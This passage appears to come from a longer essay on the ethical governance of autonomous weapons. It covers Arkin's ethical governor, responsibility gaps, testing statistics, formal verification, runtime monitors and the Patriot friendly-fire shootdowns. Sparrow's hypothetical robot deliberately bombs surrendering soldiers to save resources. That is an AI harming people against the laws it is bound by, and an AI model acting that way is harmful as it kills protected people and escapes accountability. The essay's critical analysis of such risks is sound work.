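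Arkin and his colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code. But the people they hold responsible don't include anyone who vouches for the robot's perception, although many wrongful attacks would probably begin with a misidentified target.

To test the prototype, an experimenter acted as an inexperienced user in two missions. One was the cemetery mission from the governor's simulation. The other re-created video footage in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents, killing two, and the pilot is then told to kill the wounded survivor. The program displayed the relevant rules both times, which shows that it can find the right text. Arkin and his colleagues left it to further experiments to test whether operators will read the rules or act on them. Most people click through software licences without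 reading them, and an operator on the tenth mission of the week may do the same with the rules.

In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use these systems as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgement. The advisor makes that harder, because an officer who has signed can't easily claim afterwards that the machine decided. However, the officer might treat the completed checklist as proof that he did his duty.

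### Permitting fire and stopping it

Arkin and his colleagues make it much harder to override the governor to allow an attack than to stop one. If the governor forbids an attack, two people must separately authorise it with codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The program first lists every prohibition the attack would violate, and the operator has to tick off each one. It then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One operator can stop an attack that the governor has permitted at once, without reading any explanation.

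This difference makes sense because a mistaken permission may lead to a war crime, while a mistaken stop usually means only that the army loses a target, though it can do more harm if the robot was defending soldiers under fire. The permissive override exists for what Walzer calls an imminent catastrophe, when a leader may have to break the laws of war and bear the guilt for it. Arkin and his colleagues generally advise against using it and suggest that designers might be wise to leave it out.

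Responsibility is clearest when somebody overrides the constraint. In Arkin's terms, the robot then stops being autonomous and becomes an extension of the soldier, so the people who overrode the constraint take full responsibility for what follows.

The published logic has a flaw, though. The robot may fire if exactly one of two statements is true: "the governor permits the attack" or "an override is active". Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it. Both statements are now true, so the robot holds fire. Then an ambulance arrives, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still active, exactly one statement is true, so the override meant to stop the attack now permits it. The two-key check might catch this in practice, but designers could avoid the problem with separate signals for "stop" and "permit", where "stop" always takes priority.

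### An army restraining itself

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that Arkin's term "ethical governor", taken from Watt's steam engine governor, is dangerously misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wanted the governor to work, because a runaway engine could wreck itself. An ethical governor makes an army give up attacks that might help it win, yet the same army pays for the governor, chooses its settings and maintains it. Matthias concludes that this makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

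An army that is losing too many targets could lower the certainty required to identify a combatant from 0.95 to 0.80. The governor would still apply its rules correctly, and its records would show no violations. Requiring two keys wouldn't help much if both keyholders were officers under the same pressure to win.

Armies have their own reasons for restraint, so "impossible" seems too strong. They don't want to bomb their own troops, lose allies or turn the local population against them. An army will probably maintain a rule that keeps its robots away from its own positions. It has less reason to maintain one that spares enemies who surrender where nobody can take them prisoner.

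Matthias developed the criticism in an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch* (2012). He said that an impartial morality would sometimes favour the enemy, so an army will install a version that favours itself. He also pointed out that the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin quotes in his book, protect civilian objects but make enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets. As Matthias reads them, these targets could include airliners. The governor gives prohibitions priority, so it would block an attack on an airliner, provided the robot recognised it as civilian.

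Matthias's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. A closed group of military officials writes the rules, and neither the public nor the enemy can inspect the code. He wants independent outsiders to design the moral software and the public to be able to examine it. Publishing all the code would help an enemy evade the weapon, so a workable compromise might be to have it examined by inspectors from outside the army who are sworn to secrecy.

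Matthias also objects that the governor leaves no room for conscience and dissent. Arkin and his colleagues insist that a robot should refuse an unethical order. But it can refuse only on grounds its army has programmed into it, whereas a soldier can object to something his whole chain of command considers lawful.

A related charge is that research on ethical governors is a smoke-screen that makes weapons development look responsible whether or not any governor ever works. Matthias comes close to this in the interview when he says it's no wonder that Arkin, with money from the US Army, reports successes and wants to reassure the public. Communications of the ACM reported that Arkin had proposed the project to the Army Research Office, but that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use his system. Funding research without adopting the result is consistent with a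 smoke-screen, but also with ordinary research that isn't ready. Arkin's own lists of unsolved problems also do little to reassure the public. To establish the charge, critics would have to show that the research made it easier to field weapons without a governor, for example because officials cited it in defence of them.

### One line of code

Even a governor built in good faith may give an army abilities that it could misuse. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield describe a laboratory game in which a robot called Walter had the location of a hidden ball and could predict a human player's choice. In one version, Walter used this information to help the player. The researchers then changed a single line of code, which evaluates how desirable each action is, and Walter itself went to the rewarded button, regardless of what the player wanted.

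They argue that the knowledge and prediction a robot needs to behave ethically can serve other purposes equally well. A weapon that can recognise wounded soldiers to spare them can also single them out to kill. Changing the weapon's purpose in this way is worse than removing the governor, which would only leave the army with the weapon it would have had anyway. The two keys protect against a rogue programmer, but not against an army that decides to make the change.

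External limits avoid part of this problem. A robot that only checks whether it is inside a box gains no ability to find wounded people, and reversing the check would only send it outside the box. A list of hospitals to avoid is more dangerous because it could just as easily be used as a list of targets.

Matthias's objection also applies to external limits, since the same army draws the box and can enlarge it. But an outsider can check limits more easily than internal rules. An inspector can see at once that a box has grown from 5 to 50 square kilometres, but may need thousands of test images to find out how a lower certainty threshold has changed a robot's behaviour. Physical limits are even harder to loosen without anyone noticing, since no commander can make a drone with fuel for ten minutes search for two hours.

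### Sparrow's impossible choice

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a court could not fairly blame anyone for what some future autonomous weapons do. He uses "autonomous" for machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values and revise them through experience, which requires more than selecting their own targets.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous military robot deliberately bombing a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. This would be a war crime if a person did it, so somebody should be held responsible, but Sparrow finds a problem with blaming each candidate.

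The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army about the risk, and a machine that learns will eventually make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

A commander who deploys a military robot accepts a risk, as an artillery officer does when firing a shell that may land off target. But the more autonomy the robot has in choosing targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.

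The machine itself can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that would make people regret punishing it wrongly. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put someone who matters morally at risk.

Sparrow thinks robots may long remain like child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but aren't mature enough to be blamed. He argues that somebody must be responsible when a robot kills, because treating an enemy's death as nobody's doing treats him like vermin, and because war crimes would otherwise be impossible to prosecute. An army could declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow thinks this might punish an officer for something beyond his control. Using the robot is therefore unfair either to its victims or to the officer.

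Even if robots wrongly kill fewer people than human soldiers do, as Arkin hopes, they will still make mistakes, and there may be no one accountable for the harm they cause (NDU Press 2020). But Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to many weapons. He accepts that a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be similar enough to artillery for the commander to be responsible. Harpy is in this category, as are probably most of the autonomous weapons that armies use today.

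### What a commander controls

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich replies that Sparrow's kind of argument wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He argues that they do, because a commander can make sure a weapon kills nobody by keeping it in its crate. He also argues that commanders can be responsible because they are in command.

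This argument is persuasive when the harm was foreseeable. A commander who sends an untested robot into a crowded town can hardly excuse himself by saying he didn't choose whom it would kill. The argument is weaker when a robot with an excellent record does something nobody had reason to expect. If such a robot kills prisoners, the commander isn't guilty of murder just because he controlled whether it flew.

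Existing law may help decide who is responsible for what a robot does. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. A superior can also be liable for subordinates' crimes that he should have known about and failed to prevent. It is unclear how well this fits robots, because a robot that can't form an intention hasn't committed a crime in the ordinary sense.

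Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, dispute the comparison between robots and child soldiers. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Handing a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, even if that person is nearly competent. On this view, the more Sparrow's robot resembles a child, the easier it is to blame whoever deployed it.

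### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller think responsibility for robots should work as it does for bridges. A bridge has to meet a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that the law or morality requires. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because somebody drove a 7-ton lorry over it when it was marked for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, nobody may be to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

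Public authorities would set how reliable armed robots must be, engineers would build them to that standard, and commanders would use them only in approved conditions. Each would be to blame for deaths caused by their own failure. A robot might still kill a civilian even if everyone had done their part, and then nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this result, but they distinguish blame from responsibility. They note that a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect even though it was right to sell the drug.

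They set two conditions on the tolerance level. Robots must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than human armies would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The second condition is stricter than Arkin's comparison with soldiers. A robot that killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do would still fail if engineers could build one that killed a quarter as many.

Civilians might complain that robots remove all risk from the attacker's soldiers but leave civilians with some. Simpson and Müller answer with an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 die on average. One policy would cut expected deaths to 11 but make a million people five times less safe than before, and those people could reasonably object. Another policy would eliminate the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, cutting expected deaths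 to 10. Everyone would be safer than before, though the first half would benefit more. Robots that meet the first condition would resemble the second policy.

It is hard to tell whether a robot has met its tolerance level. Suppose the authorities allow one wrongful attack in 100, and a robot makes one in its first 20. A robot that exactly met the standard would have about an 18% chance of making at least one by then (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), so the death doesn't show that anybody failed. The victim's family would have to wait for records of many more attacks, which the army would hold, and the regulator would belong to the same state as the army. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account, but a well-governed state at war may also have reasons to set a generous tolerance level.

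### Accepting blame in advance

Taddeo and Blanchard accept that people can't foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do. They propose a "moral gambit", in which designers, developers and users accept responsibility in advance for all the weapon's effects, including unforeseen ones, in the hope that nothing bad happens. The acceptance must be informed and voluntary, so an army can't make it an automatic part of holding a rank.

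Arkin's advisor similarly requires the operator to accept responsibility by typing a name. But a soldier who fears punishment for refusing hasn't accepted the risk voluntarily. The army would have to let operators decline without penalty and give them enough information to know what they were accepting.

Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill or permanently injure people, such as those that disable equipment. With a lethal weapon, the user would be gambling with other people's lives, and being willing to accept blame afterwards doesn't make that permissible. They apply this to enemy soldiers too, who may have given up their immunity from attack but have not agreed to die through a machine's unintended behaviour. Miller is more permissive, and argues that unpredictability need not rule out lethal weapons, even self-learning ones, in some restricted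 conditions.

### A missed hospital and a badly drawn box

Suppose a robot bombs a hospital. Who should answer for it depends on what was supposed to protect the patients:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first | What investigators would ask |
|---|---|---|
| The governor's rule was sound, but the robot didn't recognise the hospital | Whoever approved the perception system for these conditions, or the commander if he used it in others | Was it reliable enough in smoke, at this distance and for this type of building? |
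| The rule was missing or badly coded | The rule's author or translator | Should they have foreseen the case? |
| Two officers overrode the prohibition | Those officers | What did the program show them, and why did they go ahead? |
| The box included a hospital that was on the map | The planner and the commander who approved the box | Why didn't they exclude it? |
| The hospital opened after the planner drew the box | Whoever had to keep the information current, if anyone did | Could they have known, and how long should the permission have lasted? |

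When the robot fails to recognise the hospital, responsibility can be spread among the people who collected the training images, built the classifier, tested it and set the threshold. Each may have done a reasonable job, and the operator who accepted the rules probably knew little about their work. When the fault is a badly drawn box, fewer people are usually responsible, and a court can ask whether a competent planner would have found the hospital, which doesn't require knowing how a neural network works.

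External limits lose much of this advantage when the weapon has to choose among targets inside the permitted area. If it mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher there, investigators must again examine the classifier. But the commander, not the machine, chose the area, so they can still ask why he sent a weapon that confuses the two to a place where lorries drive.

Using both kinds of constraint can make responsibility less clear, because the planner and the engineers can each blame the other for missing a hospital. Arkin's advisor could help, because it already requires people to confirm the locations of kill zones before a mission. The army could have one named person sign for the box and another for the robot's ability to recognise what might be inside it, so that neither could assume the other had checked.

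## How far each approach contains unpredictable behaviour

An officer who certifies that a robot can recognise hospitals needs evidence, and before a war most of it has to come from tests. Tests can establish less than people often assume, and internal rules and external limits compensate for this in different ways.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a weapon has an unknown chance p of attacking the wrong thing in each trial, and testers run n independent trials without a single error. The probability of a record that clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this probability at 5% or more is roughly

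p = 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no errors, they show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials can't show that. A single error would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

The number of trials becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which uses self-driving cars as its example, notes that some systems must be so reliable that failure-free testing alone could never give enough confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious way to combine tests with prior knowledge. This could make the required testing feasible if assessors already have good reason to trust the vehicle. But the paper also says that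 tests of one version of a machine-learning component probably can't support claims about the next version, because nobody can explain how the component works.

The bound also holds only if the trials resemble the situations in which the weapon will be used, in the same proportions. Engineers call these proportions the operational profile. Suppose a weapon errs in 0.01% of scenes on open roads and 1% of scenes in villages. Testers who use only open roads will find an error rate of about 0.01%. If a fifth of the scenes in the war are in villages, the actual rate will be about 0.2%, roughly twenty times what the testers found.

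Nobody knows what conditions the weapon will face in the next war. The army may not know which country it will fight in, and the enemy will try to create scenes that confuse the weapon. A test range has few real civilians, and those who take part know that nobody will shoot them. If 3,000 trials use the same ten lorries on the same range, they are not independent.

Testers can deliberately look for difficult scenes, but Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that finding faults this way doesn't give an error rate unless testers also know how often each fault would appear in use. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average, so fixing many of them would hardly have made the software safer. Simulation makes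 difficult scenes easier to run, but Zhao and colleagues say engineers still lack rigorous methods for measuring how faithful a simulation is and converting any inaccuracy into a figure for risk.

### The same weapon in two places

A hypothetical example shows what the constraints add when a weapon's error rate is known, and what happens when it isn't. The weapon mistakes 0.1% of the civilian vehicles it sees for targets. It sees each vehicle once, in one area with 200 civilian vehicles and another with 20,000.

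| Constraint | Expected wrongful strikes, 200 vehicles | Expected wrongful strikes, 20,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 20 |
| Governor that catches 90% of errors | 0.02 | 2 |
| Governor that catches 90% of half the errors and none of the rest | 0.11 | 11 |
| Governor that repeats every perception error | 0.2 | 20 |
| Limit of one engagement | At most about 0.18 | At most 1 |

Sending the weapon to the emptier area cuts expected errors by a factor of 100, whereas a good governor cuts them by a factor of 10. Using both reduces expected errors to 0.02.

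The governor's 90% is the least reliable number in the table. As with the Etzionis' AI guardians, it holds only if the governor has its own evidence, separate from the target recogniser's. If half the errors come from faults the two share, such as dust on a common lens, the governor catches only 45% of all errors, as the third row shows. Tests on a range without dust could still have produced the 90% figure.

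The area limit depends less on how the weapon works, but it still depends on the error rate. If the true rate in this country is 5%, because local farmers drive an unusual kind of lorry, the expected number of errors in the emptier area rises from 0.2 to 10. The limit of one engagement would still allow at most one wrongful strike. It works without an estimate of how often or why the weapon errs, so it is the only constraint in the table that fully contains an error nobody foresaw.

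A limit on the number of shots a weapon can fire doesn't limit the harm from each shot, and a single strike may kill many people if it hits a full bus. The limit also applies to each weapon separately, so fifty drones with one shot each could make fifty wrongful attacks unless the commander releases them one at a time and checks the results.

External limits also reduce how much testing an army needs. Suppose the army will accept 0.02 expected wrongful strikes per mission. If the robot operates among 20,000 civilian vehicles, the combined error rate of weapon and governor must be below one in a million, which takes about three million error-free trials to show. If limits reduce the number of vehicles to 200, the error rate must be below one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 trials.

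### What a proof about a governor covers

Engineers can check the governor's reasoning much more thoroughly than its perception. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. One form is model checking, the state-by-state search that researchers applied to Ethan, the program that chooses plans for an unmanned aircraft.

Because Arkin's governor reasons from true-or-false assertions, a computer can check every combination of them far faster than testers could stage the matching situations. A model checker would also be good at finding mistakes like the one in the published override logic, where an operator's order to stop could turn into permission to fire. If engineers specified that the robot must not fire after an operator orders a stop, the tool would report the sequence of events that breaks this rule.

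*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) cites an earlier proof that an autonomous vehicle's program never carries out a plan it classes as unethical if it has an ethical one. The researchers then verified a different kind of robot, which scores each possible action by simulating its outcome. To do so, they converted the scores into logical comparisons of how serious a harm was and whether it fell on a human or a robot.

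These proofs can't guarantee that the robot's beliefs are true. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes the method for robots in dangerous places. The tool checks the same code that the robot will run, which avoids errors in copying the design into a model. But engineers state the properties in terms of the program's beliefs, such as that the robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot that stops in the wrong place and believes it has arrived satisfies that property. Similarly, a weapon could be proven never to fire at anyone it believes to be surrendering and still kill people whose surrender it didn't recognise.

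Dennis and Fisher propose separating evidence gathering from ethical reasoning. Several components would each gather evidence about one ethically relevant feature, such as danger to people, and a central arbiter would reason about the results. Engineers could then verify the arbiter and test the evidence components separately. This makes it clearer what the proof of the arbiter leaves out, although someone still has to measure how often the evidence is wrong.

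Formal verification also restricts how designers can build the robot. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that symbolic software, which works with explicit statements and rules, make the main decisions so that engineers can verify them. Arkin's governor fits this recommendation, but a neural network that turns an image directly into a decision to attack does not. Nallur objects that the verification of Ethan assumes a foreseen context and is therefore unsuitable for open and changing surroundings.

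Formal verification is therefore very good at containing unpredictability that comes from interactions between a governor's rules. A model checker can find an interaction that nobody noticed, like the one between Speedy's rules in "Runaround", before the robot leaves the factory. In the example of the 20,000 vehicles, though, even a fully verified governor could leave all 20 errors in place.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

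Engineers use another technique, runtime assurance, for complex software that nobody can verify. The software controls the machine while a simpler monitor checks for signs that the machine is about to leave its permitted bounds. If it is, a simple, verified controller takes over.

Suppose a neural network steers a drone that flies at 30 metres per second. The backup controller can turn it round within 150 metres, and the position estimate may be off by up to 20 metres. If the monitor switches to the backup whenever the estimated distance to the boundary falls to 170 metres, the drone stays inside regardless of the network's output. A real design would add a margin for the time the switch takes. A geographical limit can contain unpredictable software mainly because the engineers have to understand the turn and the position error but don't have to predict the network.

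The weapon's own backup can be as simple as holding fire and flying home. It has to switch to that backup before releasing a bomb, because most bombs can't turn round. Holding fire can also be dangerous. A self-driving car can usually reduce the risk by stopping, but if a ship's missile defence shuts down during an attack, the ship may be lost.

Runtime assurance is much weaker when the monitor has to judge what the machine is looking at. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a self-driving car in which a checker evaluates the main software's proposals and can switch to a fallback that minimises risk. The checker is itself a classifier, and can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by allowing something dangerous. In the paper's invented log of 50,000 decisions, it makes each kind of error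 twice.

If a log records only that four failures occurred, assessors can't tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to use the data cautiously. An armed robot's failure may let a target escape or may kill civilians, so a commander would learn very little from a single accuracy figure.

Interventions also destroy some of the evidence about whether they were needed. If a car brakes and there is no crash, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad warn that the result depends on the model used. Interventions on a weapon are probably harder to assess. If a governor blocks an attack on a lorry, the lorry drives away and the army may never learn what was in it, and if the attack goes ahead, the explosion may leave too little to identify.

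### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Official inquiries into a few accidents show how these problems combine in war. The most useful inquiries concern Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote about it for the American security think tank CNAS (2017). He said it has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode and was one of the first American tactical systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

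On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't reply. Its transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave the crew no warning. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

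People made that decision, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" only in the sense that it was operating without a direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, as US Central Command also found, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

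Eleven days later, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command found that the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified its headquarters, which also designated the track as a missile. A check by headquarters adds little protection if it relies on the same radar track as the battery.

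An internal rule against attacking friendly aircraft would probably not have saved either jet. The crews already wanted to spare friendly aircraft, but the system had labelled these two as missiles. A governor that received the same label would not have applied the rule, and the lack of a reply from the Tornado's transponder would have supported the label. A check against independent evidence might have worked. The British inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without the transponder reply.

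Several external limits would have had a better chance of preventing the shootdowns. The inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria might well have excluded the Tornado, but they would not have helped the F/A-18, which the system misclassified as a ballistic missile. A protected corridor for returning aircraft could have saved both if they had stayed inside it and the batteries had held their fire there. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended such corridors, but an enemy who discovers one can send a missile down it.

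Waiting would also have helped, since the inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado, whose flight path was changing, if the Patriot crew had delayed firing. A fixed delay is easy to program, but if the track had been a real missile, the crew might have died waiting. A cap of one engagement would have saved neither aircraft, because each shootdown was the first such mistake in its encounter.

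Nobody should have been surprised that Patriot shot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Many of those flights never came near a battery, so this is only a rough indication of reliability. But even to show beforehand that the error rate was below one in 20,500, testers would have needed about 61,500 representative flights without an error. There were also so few enemy missiles that a classifier could be right almost every time and still be wrong in a large share of its attacks. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, of which two, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

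Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot's software misclassified some aircraft and missiles. The developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the crews' training didn't cover it. The crews served as a human check on the software, but they had learned to react quickly and to trust "the system without question". Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

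The official remedies gave people more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that recommended operating Patriot manually and marking out safe areas for friendly aircraft in advance. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator involvement, but it noted that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic operation that had suited this campaign badly. Patriot intercepted the missiles it was sent to stop, and none of the nine that threatened defended areas caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Tighter limits could have led to deaths if Iraq had fired hundreds of missiles.

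More human control doesn't guarantee better target identification. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and people on the cruiser who didn't challenge one another forcefully enough. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that equipment also failed. Because the investigation found largely human causes, the incident is better evidence about human supervision than about autonomous firing.

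An internal rule would have helped the Navy jet only if the rule used better evidence than the cruiser's crew had. A protected return route might have worked, as in Iraq, but a crew expecting missiles from the same direction would be reluctant to leave one open.

### Recent wars

The Patriot and Gettysburg incidents are among the better documented cases, but both involved crews. There is much less public evidence about weapons that complete an attack without anyone approving the target. The disputed UN report on Kargu-2 drones in Libya and the Ukrainian account of the Russian V2U suggest that such weapons have reached the battlefield, but neither gives an error rate, and the Ukrainian account comes from a party to the war.

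The academic literature doesn't supply a figure for how often autonomous weapons attack the wrong target in combat. For *Trust or Bust* (2024), Cools and Maathuis searched for studies published from 2013 to 2023 that bear on trust in these weapons, and narrowed more than 10,000 results to 45. More than half of the studies they list are position papers, and none has the stated aim of measuring that error rate. Cools and Maathuis conclude that nobody can fully assure the weapons' reliability in operation, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and war puts them in unexpected situations.

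Better records would help, but calculating an error rate requires the number of encounters as well as the number of mistakes. Investigators could compare Patriot's errors with the number of flights because air forces count their flights, but nobody counts the civilian cars that a drone detects but doesn't attack on a road in Ukraine. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack may also destroy its recordings, and the wreckage of its target often lies in territory that the other side controls. An army could record what its drones detect before they lose their link, and inspect the targets when it captures the ground. Until armies do this and let outsiders examine the results, claims that autonomous weapons have proved reliable or disastrous in combat will rest mostly on individual incidents and on statements by the people who build, use or face them.
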